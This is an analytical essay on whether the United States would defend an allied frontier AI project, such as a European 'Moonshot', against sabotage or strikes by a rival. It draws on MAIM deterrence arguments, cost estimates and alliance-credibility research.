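# Would the United States protect an ally's frontier AI project from a rival? The interests that pull each way

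## What would it mean for Washington to protect an ally's frontier AI project?

The United States has promised by treaty to help defend more than thirty countries. Most of those treaties date from the decade after the Second World War, and their drafters had invading armies in mind. Several of the same countries now want to build frontier AI, meaning AI systems as capable as the best in the world. A small literature on AI and deterrence, most of it written since early 2025, debates whether states will sabotage or even bomb one another's AI projects rather than fall hopelessly behind. The United States could therefore face an awkward case in which a rival threatens to wreck an ally's AI project and the ally asks Washington for help.

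In alliance theory, the patron is the state that promised protection, here the United States. The rival is the state that threatens the ally's project, usually China, although Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on the ally's behalf. It is harder than deterring an attack on oneself because it is less credible, meaning that others are less likely to believe the state will carry out its threats and promises. Few people doubt that a country will retaliate when missiles hit its own cities, but they may doubt that it will run the same risk for an ally's. A threat to retaliate for an attack on a data centre is less credible still, since hardly anyone lives there and the patron may not regret its destruction.

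Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three forms of protection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A state can defend its AI sites so well that an attack looks pointless, threaten to punish the attacker, or make the status quo comfortable enough that the rival sees no need to attack. Defence is expensive, and the defender has to pay for it up front whether or not anyone attacks. It also has to cover every weak point, because the attacker chooses the target. Punishment draws on armed forces that the United States already maintains. An American promise to an ally would therefore probably rely mainly on punishment, with some defensive help, and its value would depend on whether the rival believed it.

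### Whose project is it?

A hosted project is American-owned compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI) on a partner's soil. The Gulf data centres of American cloud companies are the obvious example. Anyone who attacks a hosted project destroys American property, so Washington has a reason to respond whether or not it has promised to protect the project. Hosted projects may well become more common. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of large data centres planned outside the United States and Europe, though American companies will not own all of them. That is more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031.

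A joint project is one that an ally and the United States build and control together. So far, such projects have only been proposed. The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states funds jointly. Policymakers have shown little interest in the proposal. Mueller suggests in a footnote, without developing the idea, that a multinational collective that excluded China might still reassure Beijing if American allies seemed likely to restrain American ambitions. If so, a joint project would be a less tempting target than a purely American one.

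An independent project is one whose models and decisions the ally alone controls. One has now been announced. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). All seven countries belong to NATO. The initiative will combine public computing time with private money in a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private pledges at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives a total of more than €1 billion in initial funding and a start in the second quarter of 2027.

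A billion euros is not enough to buy a place at the frontier. The most detailed plan for what might be enough is Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay published in June after the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and cut off its allies more or less by accident. Leicht argues that if the best AI confers decisive economic and military advantage, and if an unpredictable White House can withdraw it over a weekend, then a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one.

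### What half a trillion dollars would buy

Leicht estimates that the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. The largest part, $275 to $300 billion, would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips and the data centres to house them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Staff would cost another $65 billion, because researchers who leave an American lab give up shares in it and would want cash instead. A further $80 billion would go towards maintaining the support of voters and host regions, which Leicht compares to bribery. The rest would cover rented computing power until the clusters open ($25 billion), the purchase of roughly half the existing AI sector in the member countries ($25 billion), energy and grid works ($13 billion) and the use of foreign AI agents in the early stages ($3 billion). The items total $486 to $511 billion, though Leicht considers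 the hardware figures reliable only to an order of magnitude.

The chips alone would be a very large order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Three million Blackwell chips would be more than a sixth of that total even if each were only as powerful as an H100, and each is much more powerful. The project would also have to buy them in a tight market. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the whole build-out.

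The first members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Washington has defence treaties with Canada, Australia and most EU members, but not with Ireland or Austria, for instance, so its defence commitments would not cover the whole coalition. Leicht leaves open the possibility that Britain, Japan and South Korea could join, but doubts they would reliably do so, partly because they need American security guarantees. The allies most exposed to a rival, especially Japan and South Korea, are therefore among the least likely to build something that Washington does not control. Leicht also expects Washington, the project's would-be protector, to put pressure on it.

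Leicht wrote the essay to be read either as a plan or as a proof that the plan is hopeless, but concludes, "In the real world, none of this will happen." Leicht has since proposed an "Alliance Engine" that would tie European industry to American labs. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks that proposal as a recipe for further capture. The Moonshot is still the most useful example because it estimates how much a truly independent project would require.

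Seven months earlier, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had given a more hopeful estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions. They argue that mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, can reach the frontier if they pool their resources. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They think no bridge power could sustain a whole programme at that level alone, but a group could. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope that a serious project would draw many of them home. They see no need to match American spending, because DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France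 came fairly close to the frontier on much less.

Leicht thinks that last argument is badly misleading, because the price of a final training run leaves out the earlier experiments, the further training that follows and the compute a lab uses to run its own AI agents. The disagreement also matters for deterrence. If the Oxford group is right, an allied project could worry a rival within a few years at a price that parliaments might approve, whereas if Leicht is right, any version they would approve is too weak to be worth attacking.

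Both start from how little compute the allies have. The Oxford blueprint gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Those shares come from data on large chip clusters that the research group Epoch AI had gathered by May 2025. A newer count, published in October 2026 as part of Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records. By that count, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The difference between 15 and 10 per cent is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the methods differ and, as the Federal Reserve (2026) cautions, the cluster figures for China are lower bounds. The newer count hardly changes the picture for the allies, since everyone outside the United States and China shares about 18 per cent, and that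 includes the Gulf states and Malaysia as well as Europe, Japan and Canada.

Allied laboratories are about as far behind as their chip supplies would suggest. Leicht finds that neither Mistral nor the Canadian-German pairing Cohere/Aleph Alpha has come anywhere close to parity with the frontier, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. Allies are adding computing power. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reported in October that Canada is joining the European supercomputer network. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the EU, which had planned five large AI "gigafactories", opened a call for seven in July. But if all seven reach the 100,000 chips that the Oxford group expected of each, they will hold 700,000 in total,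 under a quarter of the Moonshot's order. At the end of November the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Although no allied laboratory is worth a missile strike today, there is reason to think about protection now, because alliances are slow to agree on anything new and a coalition that committed the money might, on Leicht's estimate, field a frontier model within about two years.

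### Why a rival might threaten it

The argument that states will attack AI projects is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

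*Superintelligence Strategy* begins with a state that races towards superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task. If the state keeps control of the result, it may gain weapons and economic power that leave every other state at its mercy. If it loses control, everybody is in danger. A rival has reason to fear for its survival in either case, so it will not wait. It can act because large AI projects are fragile. They need enormous buildings full of scarce chips, nobody can reliably shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground can take three to five times as long. Any state that bids for dominance must therefore expect others to disable its project before it finishes. Once everybody understands this, the paper argues, nobody makes the bid. The most important development to deter, according to the paper, is what it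 calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people in the loop and each generation designs the next.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker.

Delaney thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one, and China watches American labs closely enough to notice. But even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads are enough to keep a country from being helpless.

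Delaney then supposes that China does expect to lose its power, and asks whether it would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months. China could hardly trust an all-powerful United States to leave it alone. But it would fear retaliation, and it might prefer to copy or steal American models. Delaney puts the probability of such an attack at 60 per cent.

The last claim, also given a 60 per cent probability, is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the planet, and China might accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But Washington might think the threats are a bluff, or continue development in hardened sites. Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims gives about 25 per cent. This estimate is one analyst's judgement, and it treats the claims as largely independent.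 Delaney points out that China's willingness to attack depends on how it expects Washington to react.

In an earlier essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney explain why nuclear deterrence is a poor analogy for AI. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Outsiders may not be able to tell how advanced or dangerous a project is. An attack might fail or delay the project only until its owners rebuild, and it might also lead to escalation. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese leader who meant only to slow a training run would be taking a risk on how Washington interpreted the attack.

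Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. They add that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it does not need the certain retaliation or clear attribution that nuclear deterrence depends on. Their threshold is the intelligence recursion, which they expect to take months or years, so other states could detect it.

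The point about ambiguity seems right, but the one about the threshold is less convincing now. Leicht describes frontier labs in mid-2026 where AI agents already write and run much of the code, while people supply ideas and attend meetings. From the outside, a lab where people still choose the experiments looks much like one where they no longer do, so a rival trying to tell them apart may act too early or not at all.

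James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. If a country with a well-run nuclear force stays safe whatever its rival's AI can do, the fear that motivates MAIM has little basis. Mueller in effect answers that leaders act on what they believe, and a mistaken belief that a rival is about to become invincible could start a war just as a correct one could.

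### When the target belongs to an ally

Nearly everyone in this debate pictures China attacking an American project. Extending the argument to an ally's project requires inference, and China's motive there is weaker. Beijing would fear a large gap between its own AI and the best AI in hostile hands. If an ally's Moonshot caught up with the American labs, that gap would be no wider than before. Wrecking the project would therefore make China little safer, unless the ally shared its results with Washington or overtook the Americans.

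A rival might also attack an ally's data centres to apply pressure in a dispute over something else. Mueller thinks this could happen in a war over Taiwan. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it cannot hope to compete, and a European project would be close by. Fear of an accident could also motivate an attack, regardless of who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good cause for alarm. By that reasoning, the United States would also have a motive to stop an ally's project if it began one.

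A rival might have less reason to attack an ally's project than an American one, but it would also face fewer restraints. Attacking Canada or Australia, which have no nuclear weapons, looks safer than attacking the United States, unless the attacker takes the American guarantee seriously. The EU includes France, which has nuclear weapons but has never promised to use them to defend a data centre in another member state. An ally would also have only a handful of sites, whereas Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to cripple. Leicht's proposal to spread the Moonshot across several countries would help somewhat.

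Who backs down also becomes a more complicated question, because two governments now have to decide. The ally may back down when Washington wants it to stand firm, or refuse to when Washington wants it to back down.

An American threat to retaliate in kind should carry more weight if China attacks an ally's project than if it attacks an American one. Mueller notes that such threats work badly against a state that is losing the AI race, since it may willingly accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for damage to the leader's. But China is well ahead of every American ally, so trading one of its own large clusters for one of Europe's would be a poor bargain. However, China might respond to American retaliation by striking back at the United States rather than Europe.

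### From a threat to an armed strike

"Attack" covers very different acts. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as a ladder that starts with espionage, and Mueller suggests considering how extreme each act is and how easily the victim can prove who did it.

The rival threatens to act unless the ally stops the project, slows it down or admits inspectors. This does no physical damage, and the patron can answer with its own threat, which requires only words until somebody tests it.

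Covert sabotage damages the project while hiding that the damage was deliberate. Training runs are unpredictable and can fail without any interference, so the ally might spend months blaming its own engineers. It would have little evidence to show Washington, and it is unsettled whether a mutual defence treaty covers such an act.

An ally knows it has been attacked when an open cyberattack hits a data centre or its power supply. But it may be unable to prove who did it, and the damage may be so slight that a military response would look absurd.

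A missile or drone strike removes most of that doubt. People may die, satellites and radar will probably show where the weapons came from, and every other ally will watch what Washington does next.

Mueller argues that an attack subtle enough to hide is usually limited in what it can achieve. That offers some reassurance about deniable acts, but more for the United States than for a coalition. Leicht expects the Moonshot to be politically vulnerable throughout its first two years, with members looking for a way out and voters turning against AI. A covert attack that delayed the Moonshot by six months could end the project, while an American lab would survive the same delay.

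### A test for the patron

A simple inequality captures the choice. Washington should protect the project if

R + dV > E

R is the reputational loss that the United States avoids by protecting its ally. V is the project's net value to the United States, which is negative if Washington would rather the project did not exist. d is how much protection raises the project's chance of survival. E is the expected harm from escalation, meaning the harm a wider conflict would do, weighted by how likely protection makes it.

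The inequality follows from comparing two outcomes. If the project survives with probability p when Washington stands aside and p + d when it steps in, then standing aside is worth pV − R and protecting is worth (p + d)V − E. Protecting is worth more when (p + d)V − E > pV − R. The United States gets pV in either case, so that term cancels, leaving R + dV > E.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that protection raises the project's chance of survival by d = 0.5, Washington dislikes the project (V = −8), and the expected cost of escalation is 4. Then dV = −4.

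If the rival strikes openly, the world sees whether the United States keeps its word, and R might be 10. The left side is 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than 4, so Washington protects a project it would rather not have. If the rival uses deniable sabotage, few people learn that there was a promise to keep, and R might be 3. The left side is then 3 − 4 = −1, which is less than 4, so Washington does not protect the project.

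In the sabotage case, Washington stands aside even if E, the harm from escalation, is zero. The total of −1 still falls short, because saving the project harms American interests, as Washington sees them, by more than the small gain in reputation makes up for. The open strike is a closer call than it looks. An armed attack would probably raise E as well as the reputational stake, and once E passes 6 Washington stands aside there too. If V is positive instead of negative, Washington can easily decide to protect the project in both cases. A project worth +8, such as a hosted one full of American chips, gives 14 against 4 for the open strike and 7 against 4 for the sabotage.

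When V is negative, more effective protection also weakens the case for protecting the project. In the open-strike case, raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the left side to 3.6, below the 4 assigned to escalation. A patron that dislikes the project does best by punishing the attacker afterwards, which shows resolve, and worst by shielding the site so well that the project succeeds. An ally that receives firm speeches but no air defences might therefore infer that its patron does not want the project to succeed.

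The test leaves out a good deal. It takes the attack as given, when the purpose of extended deterrence is to prevent it. If the rival believes the promise, Washington may never have to act on it, and most of E would never be incurred. The test also ignores the ally's behaviour, although an ally that feels safe may build faster and more carelessly, which raises the danger for everyone. V is a guess about a model that does not exist yet, and Washington's guess may change sharply from year to year. The inequality also assumes a single decision-maker, whereas a president, a general and a chip company would each put in different numbers. Finally, it treats V as fixed, when Washington could try to raise it by asking for a say over the project's safety and security in exchange for protection.

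## What would the United States lose by letting a rival stop the project?

The case for protecting an ally's AI project, even one that Washington dislikes, rests mainly on R, the damage to America's reputation if it stands aside. The classic argument for a large R is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book on military threats. Schelling argued that a country's commitments are interdependent, so if the United States backed down in Berlin, Moscow would stop believing its threats everywhere else. On this view, the enemy's opinion matters more than the ally's, because the enemy decides whether to attack.

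Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviets take California and then fighting them over Texas. The Soviets could complain that Washington had misled them, because by giving up California it had practically told them they could have Texas too. Deterrence abroad works when rivals believe the United States would defend an ally's territory somewhat as it would defend California. The Netherlands is a treaty ally, so if a missile destroys a data centre there and Washington does nothing, Moscow and Beijing will wonder what else in the country they could hit.

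Commitments can also grow without anyone planning them. The United States had at most a slight commitment to defend India, but Schelling concluded from China's attack in 1962 that it might be nearly as committed as if it had signed a treaty, because it could not let China learn that seizing large territories was safe. Taiwan's government held Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland that Washington might have preferred to see fall in 1949. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, then moved many of his best troops there, where they would be hard to evacuate, and left the United States to rescue him. An ally could do something similar with an AI project, for instance by running its air defences on the project's models or hiring hundreds of American engineers.

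The patron therefore has reasons to keep its promises vague. Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes the ally's fear that its patron will leave it alone in a crisis (abandonment) and the patron's fear that the ally will draw it into a war (entrapment). Easing the ally's fear can worsen the patron's, because an ally that feels sure of support may become more stubborn and aggressive. Snyder adds that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more leverage over its ally, but less over its adversary, than a firm, explicit one does.

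Washington would want leverage over both China and the ally. A public guarantee would make China more cautious about attacking the project, but it would give the ally less reason to accept American advice about safety. A vague promise would keep the ally listening to that advice but might tempt China to test the promise. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, faced the same problem before the First World War. He eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Snyder notes that historians still disagree about whether a clear position either way would have averted the war.

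The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide how to respond to an armed attack. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026), a paper on when a state may justly break a defence promise, quotes the clause requiring each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. The United States could answer a strike on a European data centre with sanctions and a few air-defence batteries and still claim to have honoured the treaty. But its reputation would depend on what others had expected it to do.

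### Do reputations form the way leaders fear?

Many political scientists think Schelling was wrong about how leaders judge one another. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues from social psychology that people tend to explain the other side's behaviour by its character when they dislike the behaviour and by its circumstances when they like it. When an adversary backs down, its opponents are pleased, so they attribute the retreat to the situation and do not count on it happening again.

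If Mercer is right, China would learn little from American inaction over an AI project. Other allies might learn more, because they would dislike the inaction and so be inclined to blame it on American character. In *Credibility Trap* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo summarises Mercer as arguing that leaders tend to see their adversaries as resolute and their allies as weak-willed. The United States would then lose its reputation mostly among its friends, rather than among the audience Schelling worried about.

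Some allies may not want the United States to fight for another ally's project. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake, according to a passage by Mercer reprinted in Appel (2013), *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*. The French feared instead that American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic value, according to another part of the passage, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*. Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, found that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, other American allies likewise encouraged Washington to be less loyal to Taiwan. Henry concludes that allies care about whether the United States is reliable for them, and that too much loyalty to one ally can damage alliances with others. Japan might well prefer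 that Washington not risk a war with China over a European computing cluster.

Daryl Press offers a different reason to doubt Schelling. Between 1958 and 1962 the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. In *What causes credibility*, Press used American and British archives to see how officials judged those threats during the Berlin and Cuba crises. The officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, but they did not discount Soviet threats because of earlier bluffs. Soviet threats became more credible over the period because officials judged them by Soviet power and interests at the time. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) reports much the same about Germany in the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it shifted.

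Press's "current calculus" theory predicts that China would judge whether the United States would defend an AI project by how much the United States had at stake and whether it had the forces to respond. If everyone knew that Washington had never wanted the project, China would learn almost nothing from US inaction about whether the United States would fight for Japan.

*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, is the main statistical reply to Press. They argue that Press looked in the wrong place, because past behaviour shapes what leaders believe about an opponent's interests, and those beliefs are settled by the time a crisis starts, so nobody needs to mention the history. In 1982, for example, before Argentina invaded the Falklands, its foreign minister inferred from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over colonial questions. A historian who read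 only the records of the crisis itself would find no direct sign that Britain's reputation mattered.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined who starts disputes. They used a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and let the effect fade to zero over ten years. They controlled for military power, distance, alliances and democracy. They also controlled for how often the target got into disputes, because a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to face new challenges.

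Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. When they excluded challenges from the state it had yielded to, the increase was about 60 per cent. Countries without a military victory in the past decade were also 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than countries that had won one the year before. A country's record still affected its risk of being challenged after its leader changed.

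The practical size of the effect depends on how often disputes happen anyway. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting a dispute with the United States in a normal year. Doubling that adds 2 percentage points in the first year. If the effect then shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year, the extra risk over ten years is

2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 11 percentage points,

or about one additional dispute for every nine times the United States backs down. For a rival with a normal rate of 20 per cent, the same rough sum gives slightly more than one additional dispute each time. Backing down in front of China, which has many quarrels with the United States, would therefore cost more than backing down in front of a state that seldom challenges it.

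The study found that a country that had yielded in a territorial dispute was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding on other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Disputes over regimes showed a similar pattern, but disputes over policy, which would probably include one over an AI project, did not, perhaps because that category is so mixed. The study measures what happens after a country yields in its own dispute, so applying the results to a patron that fails to defend an ally is an inference. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves cite work by Vesna Danilovic, who found that interests predict the success of extended deterrence better than reputation does.

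Only the strong form of Schelling's theory predicts that an unanswered attack on an ally's data centre would make China much more likely to invade Taiwan. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that the next targets would resemble the first, so other AI projects would be most at risk. Press would expect even this added risk to be small unless Washington had a clear interest in the first project.

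How much the United States would lose would depend largely on what observers thought the dispute was about. If China corrupted a training run with malicious code, they would probably see a dispute about AI. But if a missile killed forty people near Rotterdam, they would see an attack on a NATO member's territory, which is the kind of attack most American defence promises cover.

Observers would also ask why Washington had held back. If it had spent years opposing the project, they could attribute its inaction to that opposition without changing their general view of American resolve. Allies would still learn that American protection depends on whether Washington approves of what they build.

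Fighting for a reputation does not always work. Yarhi-Milo, who believes that reputations matter, warns in Foreign Affairs that governments have little control over them. The United States fought in Vietnam partly to prove its resolve, and the experience made later presidents more reluctant to intervene. A country's reputation also depends on who is judging it. Military and intelligence officials tend to look at another country's capabilities, while diplomats pay more attention to whether its leaders behave consistently. Yarhi-Milo advises against announcing red lines that the United States will not enforce. If Washington publicly promised to protect every allied AI project and then ignored an attack, it would lose more than if it had said nothing.

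### The promise that keeps allies from building bombs

Doubts about American protection could do more concrete harm by leading allies to seek nuclear weapons, since that protection is one reason so few allies have them. From the 1950s to the 1970s, West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan considered or started nuclear weapons programmes (van Hooft 2026, *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*). President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 (Creedon 2026, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*), but there are still fewer than ten.

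Washington coerced some of these allies, but it also gave them a reason to stop, since American weapons would deter their enemies. *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026) reports that when West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it made its signature conditional on continued American nuclear protection. The promise of protection was never absolute. Rühle, a former NATO official, describes it as a refusal to rule out a nuclear response, and thinks it has still worked for decades because it was part of a much broader relationship.

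By 2026 that relationship was in poor shape. Van Hooft writes that the Trump administration announced it would acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, by any means necessary. It then went to war with Iran, alongside Israel, without notifying its allies. It also rebuked them for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s South Korea Move Fuels Growing Fears of U.S. Retreat From Asia* reports that even many of the staunchest American partners in Asia doubt Washington's long-term commitment.

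In February, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told NATO defence ministers that the United States would continue to provide nuclear protection. About 100 American bombs remain at bases in Europe, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*. The administration's written strategy is less clear. Van Hooft reads the 2026 National Defense Strategy as confirming nuclear protection for NATO, but The Cipher Brief notes that it does not explicitly mention extended deterrence.

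Creedon, a former senior official in the American nuclear weapons administration, quotes the wording behind this disagreement. The strategy asks European allies to take the main responsibility for their "conventional defense", which implies that Washington will keep the nuclear part. The passage on South Korea omits the word "conventional" and says the country can take primary responsibility for deterring North Korea. Creedon worries that Seoul might read this as an invitation to build a bomb.

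Allies have begun to prepare alternatives to American protection. In March 2026 President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France will enlarge its nuclear arsenal, hold nuclear exercises with allies and occasionally station nuclear-capable aircraft on their soil. Rühle adds that France does not intend the policy to replace NATO's arrangements, and that the French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. South Korean politicians openly discuss whether their country should have its own nuclear weapons.

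Press has now applied the current calculus theory to the American nuclear guarantee. The Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarises an essay in which Jennifer Lind and Press argue that the guarantee is losing its credibility and that vulnerable allies may rush to build nuclear weapons. They think the end of the Cold War removed the interest that once made the guarantee believable, since today's conflicts are mostly regional. Rühle objects that nobody should expect certainty from extended deterrence, and finds it odd that Lind and Press would temporarily strengthen the guarantee to South Korea while helping it build nuclear weapons.

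The parallel with AI is incomplete. No American guarantee has ever offered allies protection, or access to American models, in exchange for giving up frontier AI, so an ally whose project was destroyed by a rival could not accuse Washington of breaking such a bargain. The export controls that shut down Fable 5 gave allies a reason not to rely on American models, because they cut off allies that had done so instead of building their own. The nuclear guarantee also defended allied countries, not their bomb programmes. An AI equivalent would promise to protect an ally from hostile AI and keep it supplied with American systems, so that it had less need for its own project.

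Failing to defend a project could still weaken the original nuclear bargain. If the United States didn't respond when an ally's data centre was destroyed, that ally might wonder whether it would respond to an invasion. Van Hooft thinks few states would rush to build a bomb, because it would be hard to do so undetected, but expects more of them to make technical preparations. Rühle fears that reducing or ending American protection could cause the largest wave of proliferation since the nuclear age began. Losing one data centre would be much less serious. But Yarhi-Milo reports that people tend to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe, and after the events of 2026 many allies would see American inaction as confirming their doubts.

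### Would allies turn to China?

In a 2026 essay, the research organisation Forethought argues that mid-sized democracies (Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) need a credible alternative to American AI and that only China can offer one. It says that if the United States denied them the frontier models they need for national security, they should be willing to side with China and sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to America. Forethought concedes that such a threat is far outside mainstream politics. It also advises these countries against developing frontier AI themselves, because they would struggle to catch up.

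The essay is about a United States that withholds its models, and its advice doesn't apply well to a Chinese strike. Few governments could justify to voters buying AI from the country that had just bombed their data centre. Buying from China would be easier to justify if Russia had carried out the attack, or if the attack had been covert sabotage that the public didn't know about.

Countries not involved in the attack would be freer to change sides. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that American policy has made it easier for China to tell its neighbours that the United States is untrustworthy and that they have no choice but to align with Beijing. An unanswered attack would give China a vivid example to support that argument. The Council also cites a Pew survey in which favourable views of the United States fell by double digits within a year in Indonesia and South Korea.

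Allies could hurt the United States without buying any Chinese AI. American restrictions on China's chip supply depend on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A government disappointed in the United States might enforce those restrictions less strictly or ask for more in return for hosting American data centres. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, cite research showing that countries which keep their alliance promises attract more partners and get better terms from them.

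Snyder's theory suggests a limit to this danger. In a world of two great powers, a disappointed ally has few alternatives, so its patron can disappoint it more often without losing it. Frontier AI currently has two national suppliers. Most American allies fear China more than they resent Washington, and would still do so after a Chinese attack. A gradual loss of cooperation is more likely, and it would be easy to miss at first and hard to attribute to any one decision.

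### A precedent for attacks on American data centres

If a rival wrecked an ally's project without consequences, other states might conclude that AI projects are acceptable targets, and the United States has more AI compute to lose than anyone else. Schelling worried about enemies crossing "into a new class of aggression" because, once they have done so safely, a later threat to retaliate may sound like an attempt to change the rules.

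Schelling also gives a reason to think that the precedent would not extend to American soil. An enemy that attacked American bombers at an overseas base would not expect the same response as if it had attacked them in California, because the homeland has a special status that even American property abroad lacks. If the United States left a strike on a European cluster unanswered, China would therefore learn little about how it would respond to the bombing of Texas. China could more reasonably hope for the same restraint if it attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf or Malaysia.

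Supporters of MAIM might not regret the precedent, because the threat of sabotage deters a government from seeking AI dominance only if it believes its rivals would carry out the threat. If every attack on an AI project were likely to start a war, the United States would find it harder to threaten a Chinese project that was racing towards superintelligence. If Washington punished China for sabotaging an ally's project, it would be condemning a tactic it might one day want to use itself.

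This reply is persuasive when the ally's project is approaching an intelligence recursion, the threshold MAIM is meant to stop states from crossing, but much weaker when the ally is only catching up. A threat deters a state from crossing a threshold only if staying below it keeps the state safe. If rivals attack projects that are nowhere near dominance, a government has no reason to hold back and good reason to build faster, in secret and underground. An American response to such an attack could therefore support MAIM, if Washington made clear which projects it would not defend. But a rival could claim that it had seen signs of danger, and outsiders would struggle to check that claim.

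Allies might not support a complete ban on attacks either. Forethought proposes that allies eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington took their chips and then cut off their access to American AI. Any government that adopted this idea would want American data centres to be vulnerable, at least to itself.

### When nobody can prove who did it

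A deniable attack should damage America's reputation less than an open one. Observers can blame the United States only if they know that an attack took place and who was responsible, and believe that the United States also knew and chose not to act. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo built their measure of bad reputation from cases where a country plainly gave in without fighting, because observers can interpret other outcomes in several ways. A training run that fails for unknown reasons is nothing like those cases, since most of the world would see a technical problem.

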